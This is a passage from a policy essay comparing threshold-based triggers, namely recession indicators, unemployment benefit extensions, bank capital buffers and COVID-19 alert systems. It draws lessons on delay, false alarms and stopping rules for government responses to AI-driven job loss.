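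The same episode shows that a rule designed to detect sudden recessions could entirely miss a gradual displacement of workers by AI. Sahm notes that unemployment had risen by nearly one percentage point over three years. Because the rule looks back only a year, a steady rise at that pace gives a reading of about 0.33, and the actual reading at the time was 0.35. Unemployment could climb steadily from 4 to 10 percent over 15 years without ever triggering the rule. By September 2026, the *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* stood at 0.00, which means only that unemployment was no higher than its lowest point of the past year.

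### Better indicators and the limits of past data

Michaillat and Saez improved on the Sahm rule by adding job vacancies, which employers report in a separate survey. Their indicator is the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in the vacancy rate, so it increases only when both get worse. In June 2003, for example, unemployment rose enough to reach the Sahm threshold without a recession, but vacancies had fallen much less. With fewer false alarms of this kind, Michaillat and Saez could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Their rule detects recessions an average of 0.8 months after they start, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. Adding a second source therefore reduced false alarms without the delay of waiting for a second reading of the first.

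They also added an upper threshold of 0.8, above which every past case was a recession. Between the two thresholds, the probability of a recession rises in a straight line. The reading for August 2024 was 0.54, which gives a probability of (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 48 percent. A government could use such a scale to prepare at the lower threshold and act at the upper one. But both surveys had crossed the lower threshold by April 2024 and no recession came, so using separate sources did not prevent the false alarm.

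*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, updated October 2026) searched much more widely, combining unemployment and vacancy data in 95,832 ways. It found 1,028 indicators that detected all 15 US recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. To choose among them, Michaillat repeatedly hid the later data, applied different selection methods to the earlier data, and scored the chosen indicators on the hidden data. Methods that favored the earliest first warning, when the probability of a recession rises above zero, did worst. The best method chose the indicator whose recession probability reached 100 percent soonest. When Michaillat simulated using the full procedure since 1978, it still falsely signaled a recession during the 2023–2024 slowdown.

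So a threshold that fits the past perfectly can still fail on the next case. *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* reports the same problem with financial crises, where thresholds tuned on past data are unstable and do worse on new data. Alessi and Detken could not set theirs entirely in real time, because that would have required at least one earlier costly boom to learn from. No country has had even one case of mass unemployment caused by AI. A government can borrow a recession threshold or choose one by judgment, but it can't measure M and F for that harm.

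### Extended Benefits

The United States has had an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefits since 1970. Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. When unemployment in a state is high enough, the Extended Benefits program gives people who have used up those weeks another 13 or 20. The program uses two indicators. The insured unemployment rate compares the number of people claiming regular benefits with the number of jobs the insurance covers. The total unemployment rate is the usual one, which counts everyone looking for work. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019) sets out the formulas.

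| Indicator | Where it applies | Required level | Required increase | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate | Every state | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same period in the past two years | 13 |
| Insured rate | States that opt in | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate | States that opt in | 6.5% | At least 110% of the lowest rate for the same period in the past two years | 13 |
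| Total rate | States that opt in | 8% | Same as above | 20 |

Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese conclude that the program has done almost nothing to support the economy early in recessions. Congress has had to pass emergency extensions instead, and those of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended.

One reason is that the mandatory indicator no longer measures what it once did. In 2018, only 28 percent of unemployed people received regular benefits, because many didn't qualify or didn't apply. As fewer unemployed people claim, the insured rate falls, so the 5 percent threshold has become harder to meet even though the law hasn't changed. Almost all the extensions between 2008 and 2013 were triggered by the total rate. *Extended Benefit Triggers*, an earlier study of the alternatives, found that triggers based on the total rate reach substantially more people. But states normally pay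 half the cost of the program, which gives them a reason not to opt in. Apart from 2009 to 2013, when the federal government paid the full cost, no more than 11 states have used the optional formulas at any time.

Workers in similar labor markets can therefore be treated very differently. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) lists each state's status on December 6, 2020. Arkansas had a total unemployment rate of 7.0 percent, nearly twice its rate in earlier years, but its extra weeks of benefits had ended in October. Arizona, at 6.9 percent, was still offering 13 extra weeks, though these were due to end six days later. Arkansas's figures would have satisfied the optional formula based on the total rate.

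The required increase can also end benefits while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's rate jumps from 5 to 9 percent and stays there. For the first two years, the rate is far above the earlier low of 5 percent. In the third year, the earlier rates used for comparison are also 9 percent, so the current rate is only 100 percent of them and fails the 110 percent test. The extra weeks stop even though job prospects have not improved. Congress temporarily lengthened the comparison to three years during the Great Recession of 2008–2009 and its aftermath, and Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose dropping the test altogether. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the test would withdraw help around the time it became clear that the loss was lasting.

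False alarms in this program seem to do little damage. States sometimes extend unemployment benefits for too long or too short a time because the first unemployment figures contain errors. In *The limited macroeconomic effects of unemployment benefit extensions*, Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis used later revisions to identify these errors and isolate the effect of the extra weeks. According to Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, the study found effects on unemployment close to zero, with one more month of benefits changing the rate by at most 0.04 percentage points. That supports a loose threshold for extending benefits, but it doesn't show how much harm would come from wrongly slowing AI deployment.

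### How delays add up

Even an accurate trigger takes time to have an effect. The delay has six parts, and recent US recessions give an idea of how long each can last.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Collection | The Sahm rule needs three months of unemployment figures |
| Publication | Unemployment figures come out in the first week of the following month |
| Confirmation | The official announcement of a recession comes 6.3 months after its start, on average |
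| Decision | Congress passed the 2008 stimulus payments in the second month of the recession |
| Implementation | The tax agency expected to need 60 days to program its systems for those payments |
| Effect | Households spent 50 to 90 percent of the money within three months of receiving it |

Confirmation is slow because the people responsible want to be sure. The committee that dates US recessions, at the private National Bureau of Economic Research, waits until later data revisions are unlikely to change its decision. It took 11 months to announce that the Great Recession had begun. Revisions can be large enough to justify this caution. Michaillat cites the 2001 recession. The output figures available in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a downturn, but by the end of that year the revised figures showed three successive quarters of decline.

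Better methods remove only some of this delay. In Michaillat's simulation, the first warning came 5.2 months before the official announcement, on average. The method detected the recession with certainty 4.8 months after it began, about six weeks before the committee announced it.

An automatic trigger removes the decision step and lets officials prepare the payments in advance, but it isn't always faster. In 2008, Congress acted on February 13, and the payments went out between May and July. The Sahm rule would have been triggered by the April unemployment figure, which came out in early May, so automatic payments could hardly have arrived much sooner. The larger gain would have come later, because Sahm's proposal also committed the government to further payments while unemployment stayed high.

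The delay is much longer for indicators that come out once a year, such as many democracy scores. Suppose an index for each calendar year comes out the following March, and conditions begin to worsen in January. The first figure to show the change appears 14 months later. If the government waits for a second reading to confirm it, 26 months will have passed. By then, a harm that doubles every year would be about 4.5 times its original size (2^(26/12)). Taking six more months to choose a policy and put it in place would bring the harm to about 6.3 times its original size.

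A change that begins in October could take longer to notice, because it would affect only three months of that year's figure. It might not be visible until the next year's figure appeared, 17 months after the change began. A monthly series averaged over three months would show a January change by early April, when a harm that doubles every year would have grown by only about a fifth.

Delay therefore affects where the threshold should be. Suppose a government wants to act before AI has eliminated 9 percent of clerical jobs, the share lost is doubling each year, and it takes 26 months to get from the first change to a confirmed reading. The government would need to set the threshold at about 2 percent. Such a low threshold is closer to ordinary variation, so it produces more false alarms, and the usual way to reduce those is to wait longer. Faster statistics are the best solution because they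 shorten the delay without making the alarm less accurate. Few harms double every year for long, though, and delay matters much less for a harm that grows slowly.

### When to stop

A policy can start and stop at different values of an indicator, as the hose ban in the drought plan does, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. For example, a government might start paying extra benefits when unemployment reaches 6.5 percent and stop only when it falls below 5.5 percent.

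Under the mandatory formula for Extended Benefits, by contrast, the Hawaii Department of Labor explains that benefits end when the insured unemployment rate drops below the same 5 percent or 120 percent threshold that started them. To prevent constant switching, each state must stay on for at least 13 weeks once it qualifies and off for at least 13 weeks once it stops qualifying. This rule is simple, but a state whose unemployment rises again soon after the cutoff has to wait.

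Sahm's proposal makes a first payment when the unemployment rate rises by 0.50 percentage points. Payments continue in later years only if unemployment climbs at least 2.0 points above its initial rate, and they end once it is back within 2.0 points of that rate. The payments shrink as unemployment falls from its peak. If unemployment started at 5 percent, peaked at 10 and has fallen to 9, people receive (9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds, of the first year's amount. This gradual reduction makes the exact stopping point less important. In the Great Recession, by contrast, a payroll tax cut expired at the end of 2012, when unemployment was still 2.7 points above its earlier level.

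All these rules rest on the assumption that unemployment will eventually come down. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for human labor, which would call for more permanent responses. After a lasting fall, unemployment might never return to its old rate, and a stopping rule tied to that rate would then make temporary payments permanent without anyone deciding to. A rule that compares unemployment with recent years would end the payments too soon, as the Extended Benefits rule does. It would be better to set a date by which the legislature must either end the program or make it permanent, and to continue payments until it decides.

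Slowing deployment raises a different problem, because a limit can seem unnecessary when it is working. If a limit on AI in insurance keeps clerks in work, the hiring figures will recover, and a rule based only on those figures will lift the limit. Insurers could then replace the clerks. A government could ease the limit in stages and check hiring after each one, or require evidence that displaced clerks can find other work before lifting it completely.

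## The capital buffer that bank regulators raise and release

Bank regulators faced the same problems of thresholds, delay and stopping rules when they designed the countercyclical capital buffer after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The buffer is extra capital that banks must build up when lending is booming and may use when conditions worsen. Capital here means shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorb a bank's losses before depositors lose anything.

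The buffer is a tool of macroprudential policy, which aims to protect the financial system as a whole. A bank that has lost money can protect itself by lending less. But if every bank does this at once, healthy companies can't borrow, some fail, and the banks lose more money. Ordinary supervisors, who examine banks one at a time, could miss this danger, just as a test of a single AI model would miss harms that depend on how many employers adopt it.

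### From lending figures to a buffer

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation. Central banks and bank supervisors use the committee to agree on international standards, which each country then puts into its own rules.

A regulator first divides total credit to households and non-financial companies by GDP. This total includes bonds and loans from non-bank lenders, because a lending boom can hurt banks even if they didn't finance it.

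The regulator then subtracts the long-run trend of this ratio. Credit tends to grow faster than GDP as a financial system develops, so a high ratio is not a warning in itself. The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth curve through economic data. If c is the actual ratio in each quarter and μ is the trend, the filter finds the values of μ that minimize

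Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. A large λ therefore gives a trend that is almost a straight line. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 when they study business cycles. The committee uses 400,000, on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long (1,600 × 4⁴ is roughly 400,000). Regulators recalculate the trend every quarter, using only the data available at the time.

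The difference between the ratio and its trend is the credit-to-GDP gap. The guide gives a buffer of zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points, and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets once it reaches 10. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with safer ones counted at less than their full value.) In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

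In the first quarter of 2006, for example, credit in the United Kingdom was £1,708.1 billion and GDP was £1,271.4 billion, a ratio of 134.3 percent. The trend was 128.1 percent, so the gap was 6.2 points and the buffer would have been 2.5 × (6.2 − 2) / 8, or about 1.3 percent. A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed about £2.6 billion of extra capital.

| UK quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer under the guide |
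|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

Regulators announce an increase up to 12 months in advance so that banks have time to raise the money, while a reduction takes effect immediately. The Basel Committee therefore wanted a lower threshold that the gap would cross at least two to three years before a crisis, but not in normal times. It chose the upper threshold so that the buffer would be complete before major crises. Three years before the crisis, Britain's gap passed the lower threshold of 2, but it didn't reach the upper threshold of 10 until the third quarter of 2006. With a full year's notice, the last part of the buffer would have become compulsory just as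 the crisis began.

### How well the gap has predicted crises

Much of the evidence comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared possible indicators using data on 49 banking crises in 36 countries. They had enough data to test the gap on 36 of the crises. A signal counted as correct if a crisis began within the next three years.

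Lowering the threshold from 10 to 2 raised the share of crises the gap detected from 67 to 89 percent, but it also raised the share of quiet periods with false alarms from 11 to 38 percent. A regulator who gave equal weight to missed crises and false alarms would find the two thresholds almost equally useful. Among indicators that detected at least two-thirds of crises, the gap had the lowest ratio of false alarms to correct signals. Bank profits were a very poor signal because they are much the same in an ordinary good year as in a dangerous boom.

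The gap usually begins to widen three or four years before a crisis, sometimes earlier. The test counts a signal five years ahead as a false alarm even if the danger was already building, so the false-alarm rates make the gap look somewhat less useful than it is. The gap can also miss a crisis completely. Germany's gap averaged about −11 in the year before the 2007 crisis, because German banks had taken their risks abroad and the gap measures domestic borrowing.

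*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) repeated the exercise for 42 economies and 30 crises. It measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The gap scored between 0.75 and 0.81, depending on how many quarters before the crisis it was measured. This means that the gap is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter than in a randomly chosen quiet quarter about three-quarters to four-fifths of the time.

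Their best threshold was 9, which caught 80 percent of crises. But many alarms were false, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimated about a 50 percent chance of a crisis after a reading above the threshold. A second source of data helped, as it does with recessions. When they required property prices to have been far above trend at some point in the previous three years, the ratio of false alarms to correct signals fell from about 26 to 21 percent, but the combined indicator caught fewer crises.

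Even this record covers fewer separate events than crises. In the smaller sample that Aldasoro and colleagues used to compare indicators directly, 12 of the 19 crises were part of the global crisis that began in 2007.

### The gap in real time and in recessions

One criticism is that regulators can't know the trend until years later. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap as it would have been calculated at the time with the gap calculated from all the data up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They came mainly from the trend, because each new quarter of data can change the estimate of where the trend stood in earlier quarters. Revisions to the credit and GDP figures were small.

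Several versions of the gap would have led regulators to require extra capital between 2001 and 2003, although later data showed no excess of credit. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that a 2 percent buffer at the end of 2001 could have left US banks up to $58.8 billion short of the capital they wanted. An earlier study found that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital. At that rate, the false alarm could have reduced lending by up to about $109 billion just after a recession. However, the earlier study covered capital shortfalls in general, not those caused by new requirements.

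The BIS results partly address this criticism. Drehmann and colleagues calculated the trend for each quarter using only earlier data, so the gap achieved its score despite the uncertainty. For a regulator, it matters more whether the gap is high before crises than whether economists would calculate the same gap ten years later. But the false alarms of 2001–2003 would still have been costly.

The economist James Hamilton has objected more broadly that the filter can create cycles that aren't in the underlying data. Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, accept the objection in principle but treat the choice of method as an empirical question. They tested alternatives on 42 economies and 34 crises, and none predicted crises better than the standard gap. Hamilton's own method did poorly when it used only the data available at the time. Credit growth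 over five years did about as well as the filter, so a regulator who wanted an indicator the public could understand would lose little by using it.

A follow-up, *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?*, found that Hamilton's method produces about one fewer wrong call in ten years than the standard gap if it uses the same coefficients for every country. *Measuring Credit Gaps* (2026), from the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, proposes a modified version of the filter for emerging markets.

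Another criticism, made by Repullo and Saurina (2011) in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, is that the gap tends to be high when the economy is growing slowly. Between 1986 and 2009, the correlation between the gap and GDP growth was −0.58 in the United Kingdom and negative in five of the other six countries they studied, all but the United States. When a recession starts, companies draw on existing credit lines and GDP falls, so the ratio of credit to GDP rises. A regulator who followed the guide mechanically would have required British banks to hold the full buffer in early 2009, when they most needed to use it.

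Repullo and Saurina would instead raise and lower banks' minimum capital automatically with GDP growth. Drehmann and colleagues reply that the buffer is meant to protect banks from credit booms, which don't follow the ordinary business cycle. Inflation-adjusted credit kept growing in more than half of the recessions they examined. But they agree that the gap is a poor guide to when to release the buffer, and they found no reliable substitute. The extra interest that companies pay over government bond rates jumps when a crisis begins, but it also jumps at many other times. An indicator that helps policymakers decide when to start a policy may therefore be useless for deciding when to end it.

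### Guided discretion and the bias toward inaction

Because of these weaknesses, the Basel Committee chose guided discretion, with the gap as a starting point for judgment. Regulators must calculate and publish the gap regularly, but they may set a different buffer from the one it implies if they explain why. They should also look at other evidence, such as property prices and surveys of lending conditions, and check whether the gap has risen only because GDP has fallen.

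The danger of discretion is inaction bias, the tendency of officials to put off a decision whose drawbacks are immediate and visible while its benefits are distant and hard to prove. In a boom, banks are profitable and borrowers are happy, so a regulator who demands more capital seems to be solving a problem that doesn't exist. Drehmann and colleagues cite the political obstacles to building buffers in booms as a reason to prefer rules. Repullo and Saurina expected officials to hesitate in a downturn too, since a supervisor worried about bank failures would be reluctant to lower requirements and financial markets might react badly to a release. They argued that the result would be "too little too late", but did not test this prediction.

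The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has since provided a test. It sets the British buffer and publishes its reasons.

| Decision | New rate | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5% | Due in March 2017, but canceled |
| July 2016 | 0% | Immediately |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | June 2018 |
| November 2017 | 1% | November 2018 |
| December 2019 | 2% | Due in December 2020, but canceled |
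| March 2020 | 0% | Immediately |
| December 2021 | 1% | December 2022 |
| July 2022 | 2% | July 2023 |

The committee canceled its first increase 12 days after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. It estimated that this would free £5.7 billion of capital and allow banks to lend up to £150 billion more. On March 11, 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the committee cut the rate from 1 percent to zero and said it expected to keep it there for at least a year. That assurance matters because a bank that expects the requirement to return next month will hold on to its capital. Both times, the committee acted quickly and released the whole buffer, contrary to what Repullo and Saurina had feared. The effect of the 2020 release is harder to determine because the government was also guaranteeing loans to businesses.

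The committee also raised the buffer when the guide did not support an increase. In mid-2017 the British gap was −17.7, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, yet the committee raised the rate twice that year. The gap was so low partly because it compares lending with its trend, which the earlier boom had raised from about 110 percent of GDP in 1999 to 150 percent in 2009. Extended Benefits has a similar flaw, since it compares unemployment with its level in recent years, which may also have been high.

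Other regulators have been less active. The US Federal Reserve adopted its framework for the buffer in 2016 and had not raised the rate above zero by the end of 2025. The US gap was also negative in 2017, so the zero rate doesn't prove inaction bias. But whatever the reason, a buffer at zero cannot help when a crisis arrives. The Cleveland Fed's *Are the New Basel III Capital Buffers Countercyclical?* (2018) discusses a buffer that would fall automatically in recessions. This would remove the risk that regulators hesitate to release it, but someone would still have to build it up beforehand.

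### A buffer for normal times

The pandemic didn't begin with a lending boom, so no indicator of lending, including an improved version of the gap, could have warned of it. Countries that had waited for a high reading before raising their buffers had little or nothing to release.

Many regulators have responded with a positive neutral buffer, a rate above zero that applies when risks are neither high nor low. The Bank of England had already raised its normal rate from 1 to 2 percent in December 2019, before the pandemic, although the rate in force didn't reach 2 percent until July 2023. The Basel Committee endorsed the approach as an option in 2022. Australia has a normal rate of 1 percent, and Sweden and the Netherlands have chosen 2 percent.

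The Bank of England kept its buffer rate at 2 percent in December 2025. Spain had left its buffer at zero for years, but required 0.5 percent from October 2025 and planned to require 1 percent a year later. The BIS guidance now also covers a sectoral buffer, which lets a regulator require more capital only for a risky type of lending, such as home loans.

A positive neutral buffer reduces both of the problems that discretion creates, because officials don't have to identify a boom in time or make an unpopular decision during one. However, banks hold the extra capital in many years when nothing goes wrong, which may make loans slightly more expensive. A high reading of the gap can still justify setting the buffer above its normal rate.

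### Applying the buffer to AI

The positive neutral buffer suggests that a government should take some precautions against AI's social effects before any indicator moves. For example, it could collect a small levy from employers while jobs are plentiful and save the money for people who later lose work. Hospitals that use AI to read scans could keep enough trained staff to manage without it for a while.

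The buffer also shows the value of building up slowly and releasing quickly. A government could raise a levy with a year's notice, as regulators do with the capital requirement, and start payments as soon as unemployment jumped. Slowing AI deployment is different because the emergency measure is a new restriction. If a government gave companies a year's notice of a limit on AI, they might rush to deploy AI before the deadline. The government would do better to publish in advance which limits would apply at which indicator readings, so that companies could prepare and officials could act at once.

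Any body with similar powers over AI would need the same duty to explain its decisions as the Financial Policy Committee. Officials who must publish the indicator and justify any departure from the guide have to defend a decision to do nothing as well as a decision to act. This duty doesn't guarantee that they will act, as the many years of zero buffers show.

Banking also offers a partial answer to the argument that a careful country or company will lose business to careless ones. Under the Basel rules, the buffer depends on where the borrower is, so a foreign bank lending in the United Kingdom faces the same rate on those loans as its local competitors. A bank with 60 percent of its relevant lending in a country with a 2 percent buffer and 40 percent in a country with none needs a buffer of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 percent. A limit on AI could similarly apply wherever a system is used, regardless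 of where its developer is based. That would keep foreign developers from undercutting local ones at home, but local insurers would still have to compete with foreign insurers that used AI freely in other markets.

The main difference between the two fields is that bank regulators had decades of past crises to learn from. They could see how high the gap had been before each crisis and count the false alarms, and they still decided that the resulting threshold was too unreliable to use without judgment. There are no past cases of mass unemployment caused by AI to check a threshold against, so setting one would be closer to a guess.

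A standing precaution depends less on past data because nobody has to decide when to start it. A government still has to decide how large to make it, but can estimate that by working through a hypothetical case, as the Bank of England does when it tests whether banks could survive an imagined recession. A labor ministry could suppose that insurers laid off a third of their claims clerks within a year, then estimate how long those people would need support and how much money the fund would have to hold.

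## Alert levels in epidemics

Health departments went through several waves of COVID-19 in two years, so they could set a threshold, see what followed and change it, whereas bank regulators may wait decades for a crisis that shows whether their thresholds are in the right place. Health departments also used their triggers to close restaurants and keep people at home, so epidemic control is a closer parallel to slowing AI deployment than bank capital requirements are.

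### Early indicators and reliable ones

Health officials can measure an outbreak at several stages of infection. An infected person sheds virus into the sewers, may develop symptoms and take a test, and in a small share of cases goes to hospital and then to an intensive care unit (ICU). Measurements from earlier stages give more warning but are usually a poorer guide to how many people will need a hospital bed.

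Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, measured this trade-off in Austin, Texas. They shifted each indicator forward in time to find how many days ahead it best matched the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital. Reported cases matched best 8 days ahead, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. New hospital admissions matched best 6 days ahead, with a correlation of 0.95. For the number of patients in ICUs, admissions gave more warning than cases (6 days against 5) and had a higher correlation (0.94 against 0.68).

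Case counts were less reliable because they depended on testing. Fox and colleagues estimate that the share of Austin's infections reported as cases ranged from just under 25 percent in March 2020 to 70 percent that December. The same number of infections could therefore produce nearly three times as many reported cases in December as in March. On February 1, 2021, the city reported almost 6,000 old cases, and two weeks later a severe freeze largely stopped reporting.

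Wastewater surveillance avoids the problem because it detects infections in people who haven't been tested. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* found that, in New York State, models with wastewater data were 15 percent more accurate than those using only case counts. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* gives lead times for northern Italy, and a review, *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, gives them for Greece and Canada.

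| Place | Indicator | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Reported cases | 8 days before patients in hospital |
| Austin | Hospital admissions | 6 days before patients in hospital |
| Veneto, Italy | Wastewater | 4.25 days before hospitalizations |
| Attica, Greece | Wastewater | 8 days before admissions |
| New York State | Wastewater | Up to 10 days before admissions |
| Ottawa and Hamilton, Canada, before mass vaccination | Wastewater | 10 to 14 days before admissions |
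| Ottawa and Hamilton, after mass vaccination | Wastewater | 3 to 4 days before admissions |

The Canadian figures show that lead time can change during a single epidemic. An official who had counted on ten days' notice would later have had only three or four. Sometimes there is hardly any lead time. In *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends*, the virus in wastewater was most closely related to infections on the same day.

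### Austin's staged alerts

In spring 2020, a task force of scientists, hospital managers and city officials designed a four-stage alert system for Austin based on hospital admissions. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail. The city moved to a stricter stage when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions rose above a threshold. It moved back when the average fell below the same threshold, but had to spend at least two weeks in each stage.

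To find the thresholds, Yang and colleagues simulated the epidemic with a model that sorts people into groups: those who can still catch the virus, those who have caught it but can't yet pass it on, those who are infectious and those who have recovered. In its simplest form, such a model calculates each day's infections as

new infections = β × S × I / N

Here S is the number of people who can still catch the virus, I is the number who are infectious, N is the population, and β measures how easily the virus spreads. Each alert stage lowers β by a different amount. Yang and colleagues estimated these amounts from Austin's hospital data, which covered a stay-at-home order, a reopening and a summer surge. Their full model also divides people by age and health risk and includes random variation.

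| Stage | Average daily admissions | Example of measures | Cut in transmission | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Below 10 | Advice to wear masks and keep apart | 51% | 1 |
| Yellow | 10 to 20 | Mask mandate, some limits on bars and indoor dining | 60% | 10 |
| Orange | 20 to 120 | No indoor dining | 69% | 100 |
| Red | Above 120 | Stay-at-home order | 78% | 1,000 |

The best thresholds were those that minimized the expected total economic and social harm from a year's restrictions while keeping ICU patients within the 331 available beds in at least 95 percent of simulations. The harm assigned to a day in each stage is a judgment, and the values used imply that one day in the red stage is as bad as 100 days in yellow. Anyone who disagrees can change these values and recalculate the thresholds, which isn't possible when officials pick a round number.

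Yang and colleagues then compared their trigger with others in 300 new simulations.

| Trigger | Median days in the red stage | Chance of running out of ICU beds |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Admissions, yellow and red only | 65 | 1.7% |
| Share of ICU beds with COVID-19 patients (French thresholds) | 39 | 38% |
| New cases (thresholds from the Harvard Global Health Institute) | 42 | 0% |

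The French thresholds did badly on both counts. ICU beds fill up late in a wave, so the simulated city imposed strict measures too late to prevent a shortage and then had to keep them for longer. The Harvard thresholds prevented shortages but required three times as many days in red as Austin's. This comparison favors Austin's trigger, because Yang and colleagues had tuned it on the same model. But they also assumed that the city always detected one in ten infections, which helps the Harvard trigger, because swings in testing made real case counts unreliable.

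In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The task force calculated lower thresholds for the orange and red stages. City leaders worried that a sudden change would damage public trust, so they waited to announce it until admissions began to rise. Austin entered the red stage on December 23, and the number of ICU patients peaked at 190 on January 12, 10 below the revised capacity.

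The red stage lasted 48 days, compared with 14 in the median simulation, although that simulation assumed 331 beds. It is unclear how much the alert itself achieved. Fox and colleagues estimate that each infected person probably infected at least one other, on average, until January 18, almost four weeks after the red stage began. A separate Texas rule also restricted restaurants and elective surgery from January 10, because COVID-19 patients had exceeded 15 percent of all hospital patients for seven days in a row.

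By late March 2021, Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. This is encouraging, but the alert system may not explain all of the difference, because counties also differ in age, health and wealth. Austin's mayor co-authored both studies, so the city was partly assessing its own work.

### Germany's emergency brake

Austin's leaders could revise their thresholds within weeks, whereas Germany's parliament wrote its thresholds into law and made them automatic. Parliament did so because the federal states had agreed on an emergency brake but had not applied it consistently, according to its research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021). It was trying to overcome the same inaction bias that bank regulators face in a boom.

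The law took effect on April 23, 2021. Its indicator was the seven-day incidence, the number of new reported infections per 100,000 residents over a week. If a district exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions began two days after the third. People had to stay home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., with exceptions for work and emergencies, and a household could meet only one other person. The restrictions ended two days after the incidence had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days. The law expired on June 30.

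Further restrictions applied at higher thresholds. Above 150, shops could no longer admit customers by appointment, according to a paper from the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the states. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, Berlin's state parliament, lists a threshold of 165 for limits on teaching in schools.

Even an automatic rule relied on old information. *Spreading the disease*, a study of protests in Germany in 2020, notes that 7 to 20 days could pass between an infection and its report. With the four days from Monday to Friday included, a curfew responded to infections that were 11 to 24 days old.

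The incidence also depended on testing. From April 20, German employers had to offer their staff regular tests. *CODAG Bericht Nr. 16* (Berger, Gauß and colleagues, 2021) found that reported workplace infections in Bavaria jumped when this requirement began and later fell, probably because the tests helped break chains of infection. A measure that reduced infections could therefore push a district over the curfew threshold.

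Researchers disagreed about whether the brake worked. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) compared how fast cases grew in the 16 states before and after the brake began. Growth had varied between states in early April, but cases fell steeply in all of them after the brake. Hamburg, which had imposed strict limits and a curfew three weeks earlier, was the only state without a significant further decline, as one would expect if the restrictions had caused the fall.

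In another chapter of *CODAG Bericht Nr. 16*, Hoyer, Rad and Brinks looked instead at the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, because it depends less on testing. It had been falling since mid-April, before the brake, so they concluded that the measures might have helped but could not be the only cause. A modeling group, COVID-Simulator (2021), put the reproduction number at 0.975 on April 21, when infections were already shrinking slightly. By June 2, the group's estimate was 0.59, and it credited both the brake and vaccination.

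Phone data could at least show whether people obeyed the curfew. *MODUS COVID Bericht* (2021), by a team at Berlin's Technical University, found no change in the city's night-time activity, which had already halved by November 2020. A month later the team reported a fall in night-time activity in North Rhine-Westphalia and parts of the southwest. It also suspected that public debate about the measures had led people to go out less. If people change their behavior before a trigger fires, a before-and-after comparison will understate the trigger's effect.

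The automatic design also raised a legal problem. Before the vote, Kießling (2021) advised parliament's health committee against a rule that applied without any further decision. The statement, *Stellungnahme als geladene Einzelsachverständige*, argued that such a rule would create legal uncertainty and limit people's ability to challenge restrictions in court.

Opponents took their complaints directly to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court. It rejected them in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), almost five months after the law had expired. The judges accepted the incidence as an indicator because it gave the earliest warning and the public could easily follow it. They also held that parliament could choose 100 as the threshold. But they warned that "extensive curfews may only be envisaged in situations involving extreme danger".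 They added that the longer a measure lasts, the less lawmakers may rely on an uncertain forecast if they could have obtained better evidence.

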